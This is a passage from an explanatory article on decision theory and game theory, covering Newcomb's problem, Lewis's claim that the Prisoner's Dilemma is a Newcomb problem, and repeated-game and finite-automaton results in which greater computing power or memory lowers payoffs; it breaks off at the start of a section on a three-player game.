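# Prisoner's Dilemmas in which more computing power leads to worse outcomes, and their link to Newcomb's problem

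## The Prisoner's Dilemma, Newcomb's problem and the value of computing power

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Textbook treatments place no limit on the players' reasoning, but in some versions the players are computer programs or other reasoners of limited capacity, and one has more computing power than the other. In some of these games, the extra power leads to worse outcomes, although one would expect it to help or at worst make no difference. Either a player that can predict its opponent's move earns less than a weaker player would, or both players miss out on cooperation they could have achieved.

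Wei Dai, a computer engineer, and others on the discussion site LessWrong worked through such cases in 2009. In 2010 the AI researcher Gary Drescher distilled them into "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem, which is a philosophical puzzle about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice. Some philosophers hold that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem, which would help explain why cases of one can be turned into a variant of the other.

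### The two problems

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story. Two accomplices sit in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other, or confess, which counts as defecting. With numbers in place of prison terms, and the row player's payoff first, the game looks like this:

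| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore "dominates" cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The same holds for the other player, so two players who follow this argument get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the dominance argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs. Since players don't need to predict each other's moves, it is puzzling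 at first how an ability to predict them could matter.

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or nothing if it predicted two-boxing.

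| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is again dominance. Whether or not the opaque box contains the money, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. The argument for taking one box rests on the predictor's record. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a one-boxer can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and a two-boxer 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

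Two-boxers accept these averages. They reply that the problem rewards irrationality, because a one-boxer who wins a million would have done better still by taking both boxes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). They can also grant that a sensible person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, while holding that one-boxing is a mistake once the contents of the boxes are fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares (*Functional Decision Theory*, 2017) answer that the predictor rewards people only for the act it predicts, however they reach their decision, and that anyone can take one box.

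The people Nozick asked split almost evenly, and many on each side thought the other side silly. After Martin Gardner presented the problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, readers who wrote to him favoured one box by 5 to 2, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Professional philosophers lean towards two boxes. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose two and 31.2% chose one, according to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

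### Lewis's argument that they are one problem

Early readers noticed the similarity between the two tables. In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975), the political scientist Steven Brams described the Prisoner's Dilemma as a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem, with one player as leader and the other as follower. The philosopher David Lewis went further in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), arguing that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

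Lewis begins by giving the Prisoner's Dilemma the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. Three facts describe each prisoner's situation: (1) they can take $1,000 or leave it; (2) they may also receive $1,000,000, but nothing they do now affects whether they get it; and (3) they receive the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves the other $1,000. If both prisoners leave the thousand, each gets $1,000,000. If both take it, each gets $1,000. If only one takes it, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

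Newcomb's problem shares the first two facts, but the third is that I get my million if and only if somebody predicts that I will leave my thousand. Lewis removes this difference by dropping details he considers inessential. The prediction need not come before the choice. Predicting in advance is one good way to ensure that my choice doesn't affect the prediction, but a simultaneous or later prediction would do as well if it were still causally independent of my choice. Nobody even needs to make a prediction. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose outcome could *warrant* a prediction of what I do.

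Lewis thinks the best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the person choosing in a replica of their predicament and seeing what it does. The replica can be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer, and it need not be a good one. The most readily available replica of a prisoner is another person in the same predicament, namely the other prisoner. The other prisoner's choice therefore serves as the prediction, and the third fact about the prisoners is a special case of the third fact about Newcomb's problem.

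With Lewis's sums, a replica barely better than a coin toss is enough for the two kinds of reasoning to lead to different choices. Let A be my confidence that your choice matches mine if I take the thousand, and B my confidence that it matches if I decline. Declining is worth B × $1,000,000 on average, and taking is worth $1,000 + (1 − A) × $1,000,000. Declining is therefore better when A + B is greater than 1.001, or when their average is above 0.5005. This threshold is low largely because the million is so much larger than the thousand. In the game with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, if the other player matches my move with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better only when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

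Lewis was a two-boxer and thought it rational to defect however alike the prisoners were. His claim about the link between the two problems is only that taking a position on one commits a person to the corresponding position on the other.

José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that if a player knows enough to make a Prisoner's Dilemma a Newcomb problem, it is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) reconstructs his reasoning. For your choice to serve as a prediction of mine, we must be very alike, and I must be confident that we are. A Prisoner's Dilemma requires me to consider all four outcomes possible, but with that confidence I can no longer take seriously the two in which one of us cooperates and the other defects.

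Lewis's likely answer, already in the 1979 paper, is that the argument does not require high confidence. A reliability of just over 0.5005 is enough, and at that level the unequal outcomes are almost as likely as the equal ones, so all four remain real possibilities. If the prisoners' reliability is lower than that, Lewis says in a footnote, the two conceptions of rationality both recommend defection, and the case might still count as a version of Newcomb's problem, though an untroubling one. Badici defends Lewis along these lines, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also judges Bermúdez's argument unsound.

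That seems right for ordinary prisoners, but exact copies are a harder case. Lewis would say that the unequal cells still belong in the table, since they record what I would get if I chose differently while your choice stayed the same. This won't persuade someone who thinks your choice could not have stayed the same. So for exact copies, whether the objection succeeds depends on the main disagreement between rival decision theories.

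### What three decision theories do

Causal decision theory (CDT) generalizes the two-boxer's reasoning into a rule to choose the act with the best causal effects. A CDT agent playing against an exact copy of itself reasons that its move cannot affect the copy's, and that defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes both boxes. The predictor has usually foreseen this, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

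Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) as a replacement. An agent following TDT chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs. Against an exact copy, the same algorithm runs in both rooms, so both players get 3 if its output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect". The agent therefore cooperates. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, applies the same rule to the boxes. The algorithm's output affects both the prediction and the actual choice, so the agent prefers the output "one box" and gets the million.

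Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) gives the same two answers. An agent following UDT picks the response that looks best from its starting point, without first conditioning on what it has observed. In Wei Dai's formulation, the agent treats the world as a program that calls the agent's own program at certain points, and works out how the world would run for each possible output of its program on a given input. When the agent plays against a copy of itself, the world-program calls the agent's program twice with the same input and gets the same output both times.

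UDT and TDT differ in how they treat what the agent has learned. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent following TDT conditions on this, so it sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. An agent following UDT pays, because before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). This difference matters for computing power because the result of a simulation is also something an agent learns.

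### Logical correlation, simulation and proof

TDT and UDT both rely on a dependence between choices in which neither causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336 can be fairly sure what the other will display for the same sum. The calculators don't influence each other, but they compute the same function. When two agents' choices depend on each other in this way because their reasoning or programs are similar, the choices are logically correlated.

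Two players can be very likely to act alike without either one's choice being evidence about the other's. Suppose two strangers are each 99% certain to defect, for unrelated reasons. They will act alike about 98% of the time, but one stranger's decision to cooperate would be no sign that the other will cooperate. Howard Sobel bases an objection to Lewis on cases of this kind, and concludes in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems. Badici replies that a replica, in Lewis's sense, has to share my reasoning and not just my decision. Whether or not this reply rescues Lewis, it correctly identifies shared reasoning as the feature that matters.

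A common cause is not enough either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world where smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, forbids smoking in this world, just as it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would take one box but also smoke. They argue that the cases differ because the predictor has a model of the agent's decision and the lesion does not. This idea is clear enough for an exact copy or a perfect model, but there is no agreed way to measure how far one program's choice settles another's when the two are only somewhat alike. Several disputes about strong and weak players are disagreements about how to measure this.

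A player can predict an opponent's move in two ways. One is to simulate the opponent by running its program, or an exact model of it, until it gives its output. The other is to prove something about the program without running it. Suppose a program performs a trillion steps of arithmetic and then cooperates whatever the result. A simulator must go through all trillion steps, but a player who reads the code can prove in a few lines that the program will cooperate, because its last instruction doesn't depend on the arithmetic. If the program instead cooperates only when the result is odd, simulation may be the only practical method.

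Simulation yields one output for one input, and takes roughly as much computing as the original run. Two players cannot both succeed at simulating each other in full, since each simulation would have to contain the other, which would have to contain the first, without end. A large gap in computing power removes the difficulty for one side only: the stronger player can run the weaker one's program to the finish and still have time to choose. The weaker player cannot return the favour, but is not helpless. A short proof may establish that the stronger player, after however much calculation, always picks the best reply to whatever move it finds. Such a general fact can be worth as much as a full simulation. (Programs that read each other's code and look for proofs about each other make up a subject of their own.)

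### Why free computation cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

An agent with no opponent, such as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, cannot do worse in expectation by getting a faster computer for free. The faster machine can run every program that the slower one can finish in time, and it will produce the same output. Its owner can therefore adopt every policy available to the slower machine's owner, and some others. The best policy in this larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one.

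In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a matching theorem for information, which says that a rational agent never does worse, in expectation, by making a free observation before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces forerunners to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, explains the theorem with a bet on a racehorse, Red Rum, which wins or loses the bettor $1. If the horse has an even chance, the bet is worth nothing on average. Suppose a tipster then offers a free forecast, which is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and the horse wins 70% of the time after a favourable forecast and 30% after an unfavourable one. Someone who listens will bet only after a favourable forecast, when the bet is worth $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40. Favourable forecasts come half the time, so listening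 is worth 20 cents on average, while listening to a useless tipster would be worth zero.

The proof generalises this. Without the observation, the agent must choose the single act with the best average over all the possible findings, whereas with it the agent can choose the best act for each finding. The average result of choosing the best act for each finding is always at least as good as the best average that any single act can achieve.

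A computation not yet run is like an observation not yet made, because the agent does not know the result. The analogy is imperfect because Good's theorem assumes ordinary probabilities, and assigning probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations is a separate problem. The argument that an agent can ignore extra computing power avoids this problem, since it compares only which policies are available. That argument applies to the best available policy, and a badly written program can still perform badly on any machine.

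### What changes when another player responds

Ahmed and Salow point out that Good's theorem requires that making the observation not affect any event on which the success of an act depends. Owning a faster computer does not affect whether it rains, but it may affect what an opponent does.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. You must choose between a black box and a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if it predicted that you would look, or $2 in the white box if it predicted that you would not. The other box is empty. People who look infer that the predictor expected this, so they take the black box and get $1. By the same reasoning, people who don't look take the white box and get $2. Looking is free and the weather is irrelevant, but people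 who look still end up with a dollar less.

In another of Schwarz's examples, the chooser in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before deciding, and the predictor has taken into account how the chooser will respond. An agent following CDT has no reason to refuse to look, since it intends to take both boxes anyway. An agent following evidential decision theory should refuse, because it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so looking is a sign that the box is empty. In Drescher's "agent simulates predictor" problem, the chooser can similarly find out what is in the box, but by calculation.

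The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the opponent cooperates with players too weak to compute its move and defects against players strong enough to do so. A weak player then gets 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, while a strong player gets 0 or 1. The strong player can use every policy the weak player can, but each gives a lower payoff. The argument about larger sets assumes that the rest of the world stays the same, but here the opponent's move depends on the player's computing power.

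An opponent can have a sensible reason to behave like this. It may expect a player who has already computed the opponent's move to treat that move as fixed and defect, by the dominance argument. The opponent would then get 0 by cooperating. Before the upgrade, the same two players might have cooperated because they reasoned similarly.

The strong player can ignore the extra power, but doing so helps only if the opponent can foresee it. In Schwarz's example, a person who reliably never looks will find $2 in the white box, because the predictor is good at telling who looks. An opponent who sees only the size of the machine, and cannot tell what its owner will do with it, has no reason to treat an owner who abstains differently from one who does not. An owner who abstains in private therefore still suffers the disadvantage of having the power, without using it.

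Gregory Wheeler describes as accepted lore the view that apparent exceptions to Good's principle always involve a hidden cost of learning. One can describe the present cases this way without contradicting the mathematics, by counting the bad response that computing power provokes as a cost of having it. But this cost is unusual, since a player may incur it merely by being *able* to compute something.

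Extra computing power can lead to two kinds of loss. In a **joint loss**, both players end up worse off than if the stronger player had been weaker. For example, two players who would have cooperated for 3 each might defect for 1 each after one of them gets a better machine. In a **relative loss**, the stronger player earns less than the weaker player in the same game. In a single round with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, this happens only when the stronger player cooperates and gets 0 while the weaker player defects and gets 5. Neither kind of loss implies the other. If both players fall from 3 to 1, there is no relative loss because they still earn the same amount, and if the weaker player gets 5 against the stronger player's 0, there is no joint loss because the weaker player does better than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

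## Repeated games in which foresight or memory lowers the payoff

Wei Dai described an early case of this kind in late 2003, in a message to Armchair, an economics mailing list. The message was about why natural selection has not made everyone cleverer, given that some people are much cleverer than others. Big brains use more energy and make births more difficult. Wei Dai proposed that cleverness also has a social disadvantage, because in some games other people have good reason not to cooperate with someone known to be clever. The example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who defects in one round can suffer for it in a later one. Cooperation can therefore be in a player's own interest even if the player cares only about payoffs.

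### Players who can foresee which rounds stay private

A large population pairs off at random in every round, and each pair plays one Prisoner's Dilemma. In this example, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −10. The game goes on forever, and players value a payoff one round away at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. After each round, the outcome of each match becomes public with probability 0.5. Otherwise only the two players involved know what happened, and they are unlikely to meet again.

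Suppose all players start out "good", and anyone who publicly defects against a good player permanently becomes "bad". Good players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. A bad player has no reputation left to protect, so it defects too and gets 0 in every round.

While everyone follows the rule, everyone gets 2 a round. A player who defects against a good partner gets 3 instead of 2 in that round. Half the time, the defection becomes public and the player loses 2 in every later round. That loss has a present value of 2δ/(1 − δ), so the expected loss is half of that, or δ/(1 − δ). When δ is at least 1/2, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain of 1, so nobody can profit by breaking the rule, and cooperation is an equilibrium.

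Now suppose that a computer picks the public rounds using a hidden pattern, and that a few "smart" players can recognise it. They know before they move whether the outcome will become public, and everybody knows who they are. When a smart player foresees a private round, defecting brings a higher payoff and has no later cost. In public rounds, smart players cooperate to stay in good standing. A normal player, who cannot tell the rounds apart, faces these payoffs against a smart partner:

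| Normal player's move | Public round (smart partner cooperates) | Private round (smart partner defects) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −10 | −4 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

A normal player who defects against a smart player gains 5.5 on average, compared with 1 against another normal player. The expected penalty is still about δ/(1 − δ) if smart players are rare. Normal players will therefore cooperate with smart ones only if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 5.5, so δ must be at least 11/13, or about 0.85. If δ is between 1/2 and 11/13, normal players can sustain cooperation with each other but not with smart players.

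The threshold rises as smart players become more common, because a normal player in good standing then has to cooperate more often with partners who defect half the time. If 10% of the population is smart, good standing is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 a round to a normal player, and the threshold is about 0.89. If a third of the population is smart, good standing is worth nothing, and normal players won't keep to the rule no matter how patient they are.

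Normal players can instead treat smart players as bad from the start, which leaves smart players no reason to cooperate with them. Suppose that 10% of players are smart and δ is 0.8. Normal players meet each other 90% of the time and get 2 when they do, so they average 1.8 a round. Smart players get 0 from normal players. They also get 0 from each other, because they meet so seldom that cooperating in public rounds would require a δ of at least 0.91. If nobody could foresee the private rounds, everyone would get 2. Foresight therefore causes a joint loss, since everyone is worse off than without it, and a relative loss, since smart players do worse than normal ones.

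In a more patient population, with δ at 0.95, the original rule can survive, and smart players average 2.35 a round while normal players average 1.4. But Wei Dai noted that normal players could upset this outcome if they all started defecting against smart partners together, which would raise their average to 1.8. A normal player who did so alone would acquire a bad reputation.

### Does the ability have to be public?

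The smart players in this example do worse because others know about their ability. A smart player who passed for normal would get 3 from normal partners in private rounds and 2 in public ones, or 2.5 on average, which is more than anyone gets without foresight. One objection is that smart people should then have evolved to hide their ability.

Wei Dai discussed this objection on the mailing list with the economist Robin Hanson. Wei Dai argued that a person who pretended to be dull in everything would lose too much of the benefit of being clever, and that being dull only in certain areas would not be an equilibrium. Hanson (2003) replied that selective dullness could be an equilibrium if it were genuine. He argued that people who faked it often got caught, so evolution may have made us truly bad at certain kinds of thinking while leaving us good at others. He gave the example of economists,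 who find it hard to conceal their way of thinking, make others wary, and are probably less trustworthy partners on average. He cited experiments comparing economists with other people, but such comparisons are weak evidence about intelligence because economists also differ in their training and in having chosen to study economics.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people are not very good at recognising what kind of partner they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Orbell and Dawes on a Prisoner's Dilemma that players could decline to play. People who intended to cooperate did better when they had this option. But they seem to have been willing to play because they assumed that others were like themselves, not because they had insight into the particular partner. If that is typical, smart players would become known mainly through gossip about their past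 behaviour. Wei Dai had small, gossiping tribes in mind, but the mathematics assumes a population so large that the victim of a private defection never meets the defector again. In a small tribe, the victim would remember, so defecting in private would be less tempting.

Another objection comes from timeless decision theory. If normal players can work out how smart players decide, they will shun smart players because those players choose to defect in private rounds. Smart players who understand this will cooperate in private rounds too, and normal players will have no reason to treat them differently.

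Wei Dai replied that most creatures in our evolutionary past could not simulate a cleverer creature's reasoning. If a normal player's expectations don't depend on how smart players actually reason, a smart player loses nothing by defecting in private. Cooperating in private would also not be evolutionarily stable, since a mutant that defected in private rounds would do better than its relatives that cooperated. This seems right about evolution, but it leaves open what would happen among players who could examine each other's reasoning directly.

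### Finite automata as players with limited memory

In Wei Dai's game, being able to tell public rounds from private ones hurts the players. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, being able to count the rounds can hurt them similarly. Game theorists study this by representing the players as finite automata, which are very simple models of a computer.

An automaton has a fixed number of internal states and begins in one of them. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine its next state. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, measures the complexity of a strategy by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry it out.

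An automaton with one state must either always cooperate or always defect. With two states, it can play grim trigger. It starts in a state where it cooperates, and the opponent's first defection moves it permanently to a state where it defects. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, gives an automaton with exactly this structure as an example, and points out that the limit on states applies to carrying out a strategy, not to choosing one. One can imagine players of unlimited intelligence who have to send simple machines to play for them.

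The automaton's states are its entire memory, so they also limit how far it can count. To cooperate with a cooperative opponent for N − 1 rounds and then defect in round N, an automaton needs N states. With fewer, it must return by round N to a state in which it has already cooperated. Since the opponent keeps making the same move, the automaton then repeats the same loop of cooperative states for as long as the opponent cooperates.

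### Why players who cannot count to the end can cooperate

Two players play a Prisoner's Dilemma for five rounds, and both know when it will end. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both defect in round five because their choices can't affect any later round. Since they will defect in round five whatever happens in round four, they defect in round four too, and the same reasoning extends back to round one. Each player gets 5 in total, but would have got 15 if both had cooperated throughout. When players have no limits on computation, they defect in every round in every equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds.

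Now suppose that each player must use an automaton with at most two states. If both use grim trigger, they cooperate in all five rounds and earn 15 each. The best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate four times and defect in the last round, which would earn 17, but that takes five states. A two-state automaton that ever defects against grim trigger must first do so by round two. Defecting first in round two earns at most 3 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11, and defecting in round one earns at most 9. Neither player can do better than 15, so cooperation is stable.

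The table below gives results for players of various sizes. It covers only equilibria in which players don't randomise, and where there are several, it shows the one with the highest combined payoff. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium too.

| States available | What happens | Total payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| One each | Both always defect | 5, 5 |
| Two each | Both always cooperate | 15, 15 |
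| Five for one player, two for the other | Both cooperate for four rounds, then the stronger player defects | 17, 12 |
| Five or more each | Both always defect | 5, 5 |

When only one player has five states, that player benefits. Its automaton cooperates for four rounds and defects in the fifth, but if the opponent defects early, it defects for the rest of the game. The player with two states gets only 12 because of the defection in the final round, but it continues to cooperate because its best alternative yields 11.

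When both players have five states, each can play any sequence of five moves, so no equilibrium can include cooperation. If one did, the player who makes the last cooperative move could gain by defecting at that point instead, because the opponent was going to defect for the rest of the game anyway.

A player with two states who faces an opponent with five should therefore turn down a free upgrade to five states if the opponent would know about it. The upgrade would reduce the player's total from 12 to 5 and the opponent's from 17 to 5. A secret upgrade would help the player, because the opponent would still cooperate through round four, and the player could defect in that round and get 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 15. As in Wei Dai's game, the loss comes from the opponent's knowledge of the ability.

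Neyman proved a much more general result in 1985, for long games in which players may choose their automata at random. Take a game of T rounds and any whole number *k*. If T is large enough, and both automata have between T^(1/*k*) and T^*k* states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff per round is within 1/*k* of the payoff from mutual cooperation. With *k* = 10, for instance, both players can average within 0.1 of 3 per round with automata of up to T^10 states.

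Automata of that size can easily count to T, so the simple explanation from the five-round game no longer applies. These equilibria rely on randomisation instead. One way to build one is to have the players begin with long random sequences of moves, which each automaton must remember and reproduce later. Preparing for every possible sequence takes up so many states that the automaton has too few left to count the rounds. A player could free some states for counting, but its automaton would then fail the memory test and the opponent would defect.

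In the same survey, Neyman shows that near-cooperation is possible even if only one player is limited. The larger automaton can be any size, as long as the smaller one is large but grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. Cooperation disappears if both automata are exponentially large, because the players can then use every strategy of the unrestricted game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma of T rounds, 2^T − 1 states are enough for this, one for each series of moves the opponent might have made so far. That is 31 states for five rounds and about 10^30 for a hundred.

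On these figures, practically any real device playing a long game is limited enough for cooperation to be possible. But the theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, not that players would find it. An equilibrium that depends on elaborate memory tests may be especially hard to find, and players could always settle into mutual defection instead. The theorem also assumes that both players know the limits. A player who thinks the opponent might have an exponentially large automaton can't be sure that the memory test is using up that automaton's states.

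### The tyranny of the weak

When one player is limited and the other is unlimited, Neyman's theorem allows many divisions of the gains. Some favour the stronger player, as in the five-round example. In *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) studied how the weaker player can get the better deal, which they called "the tyranny of the weak".

In their model, the game has no last round, and players care about their average payoff in the long run. One player is unlimited. The other must use a *connected* finite automaton, meaning that the opponent can steer it from any state to any other by making suitable moves. Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, is connected. Grim trigger is not, because it never cooperates again once it has started defecting.

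Gilboa and Samet prove that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy in this game, meaning one that does at least as well as any other strategy against every connected automaton. The best way to play usually depends on the opponent, but here the unlimited player can find out which automaton it is facing. It can experiment with different moves, build a model of the automaton from its responses, and then repeat whatever cycle of moves gives the best average payoff. If it makes the experiments rarer and rarer as the game goes on, the payoff lost to them vanishes from the long-run average. Since the automaton is connected, no experiment can do permanent harm.

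This would fail without connectedness. Suppose the opponent might be using grim trigger or might be an automaton that always cooperates. It is best never to defect against grim trigger and always to defect against the automaton. The player can't tell them apart without defecting, after which grim trigger defects forever, so no strategy can be the best reply to both.

A dominant strategy makes the unlimited player predictable. The weaker player knows that the opponent will eventually find the best reply to any automaton, and can choose an automaton with that in mind. With the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, for example, the weaker player could choose a four-state automaton that defects until the opponent has cooperated three times in a row, then cooperates once and starts again.

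An unlimited player who always defects against this automaton gets 1 a round. One who cooperates for three rounds gets nothing in those rounds, but can then defect while the automaton cooperates and get 5. Repeating this cycle averages 1.25 a round, and no other strategy does better, so the unlimited player repeats it. The weaker player gets 5, 5, 5 and 0, or 3.75 on average. This is three times what the unlimited player gets, and more than the 3 available from mutual cooperation.

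With more states, the weaker player can demand even more. The unlimited player can always get 1 a round by defecting, so the weaker player must offer it slightly more than that. The weaker player does best by mixing rounds in which it alone defects with rounds of mutual cooperation, in a ratio of nearly two to one. Its average then approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, while the unlimited player gets barely more than 1. To enforce this, the automaton needs a long but not permanent punishment, such as defecting until the opponent has cooperated many times in a row.

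The unlimited player would be better off if it could not adapt and could only play tit for tat. Against tit for tat, the weaker player's four-state automaton would get stuck in mutual defection after the first round and average 1. The weaker player would do better to cooperate, and both players would then average 3. Being able to adapt therefore reduces the unlimited player's average from 3 to 1.25.

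An unlimited player could choose to play tit for tat, and if the weaker player believed in advance that it would, the threat would be pointless. But once the weaker player has settled on the four-state automaton, the unlimited player gets 1 a round from tit for tat and 1.25 from giving in. Its strategy is dominant only in the sense that it is best against an automaton already chosen, which takes no account of how the weaker player came to choose that automaton. In effect, the weaker player moves first, an idea that later discussions extended to single-round games.

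The weaker player also has to know what kind of opponent it faces, because its threat works only against one who can discover the automaton's structure and is willing to give in. Against a player who always defects or follows grim trigger, the threat leads to mutual defection. The unlimited player needs to know beforehand only that the automaton is finite and connected, because it can learn the rest by playing.

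### Why extra memory does no harm in zero-sum games

The weaker player can make this kind of threat only in games where both players can gain. The unlimited player submits because submitting is slightly better for it than fighting, which is possible because the Prisoner's Dilemma has outcomes that both players prefer to mutual defection. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the best reply to an automaton is also the reply that hurts its owner most. Gilboa and Samet show that in a repeated zero-sum game, the unlimited player can drive the weaker player's long-run average payoff down to the level that player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. This holds for every finite automaton, connected or not.

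Matching pennies is the standard example. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one of them wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. If either player chooses at random, both break even on average. But a finite automaton responds to its opponent's moves in a fixed pattern, so a player with unlimited computing power can eventually predict it and win every round from then on.

However, the advantage has to be very large to be useful. Ben-Porath considers two players who both use finite automata, which they may choose at random. The weaker player, with *n* states, can privately toss a coin *n* times and build an automaton that repeats the resulting sequence. To exploit the repetition, the opponent has to remember which of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sequences it is facing. With *n* = 20, there are more than a million. The stronger player therefore needs exponentially more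 states to win consistently. Ben-Porath proves that if it has only polynomially more, such as *n*² or *n*³, the advantage disappears as *n* grows, and the average payoff approaches what two unlimited players would get in a single round.

Extra memory never hurts a player in a zero-sum game, though it may not help. A larger choice of automata can't reduce the payoff a player can guarantee, and because the players' interests are completely opposed, a player can't expect more than that against a competent opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can do better than their guaranteed payoff, but only if the other player cooperates, and extra memory can put that cooperation at risk.

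### When ability helps cooperation

Too little memory also prevents cooperation. In the five-round game, two one-state players get 5 each, the same as two five-state players. A one-state automaton can't punish its opponent, so the opponent has no reason to cooperate with it. Going from one state to two raises each player's total from 5 to 15, and the totals fall again only when the players gain more states.

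Cooperation can also break down because players who have enough memory would prefer not to use it. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein 2018) discusses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players want simple strategies as well as high payoffs. Suppose both players use automata that play grim trigger. They cooperate forever, so neither automaton ever enters its punishing state. A player who values simplicity will therefore remove that state, leaving an automaton that always cooperates, and the opponent can then defect without being punished. For cooperation to last between such players, every state must have some use in the normal course of play, which rules out many of the cooperative equilibria that would otherwise exist.

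Neyman notes that experimental subjects often cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds, contrary to the standard theory. Colman (2003) reports that people in experiments cooperate more, and earn more, than strict rationality would allow. Their limitations may be part of the explanation, but an inability to count rounds can't be all of it, since people can easily count ten rounds. Some may care about their partner's payoff, or doubt that their partner will reason all the way back from the last round. These findings compare people with a theory of perfect rationality, not with each other, so they don't show that less able people cooperate more.

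The theory does not imply that cleverer people generally cooperate more or less, because the effect depends on what they can foresee. In Wei Dai's game, cooperation relies on players understanding that a defection today may lower their payoff by 2 in every round from then on. A player too short-sighted to see this would defect at every opportunity, like someone with a discount factor close to zero. If that player became cleverer, it would at first be a better partner, and it would become a worse one only if it also learned to predict which rounds stay private.

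## A three-player game in which the simpler program wins

In August 2009, Wei Dai described a single-round game in which a program running causal decision theory (CDT) earns more than one running timeless decision theory (TDT). Players in such a game cannot punish a defector later, as they could in a repeated game. Dai was replying to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), which claimed that TDT is reflectively consistent on a certain class of problems. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would keep its decision rule when given the chance to rewrite it. CDT is not, because a CDT agent that could rewrite itself before the prediction in Newcomb's problem would turn itself into a one-boxer.

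### The game and its arithmetic

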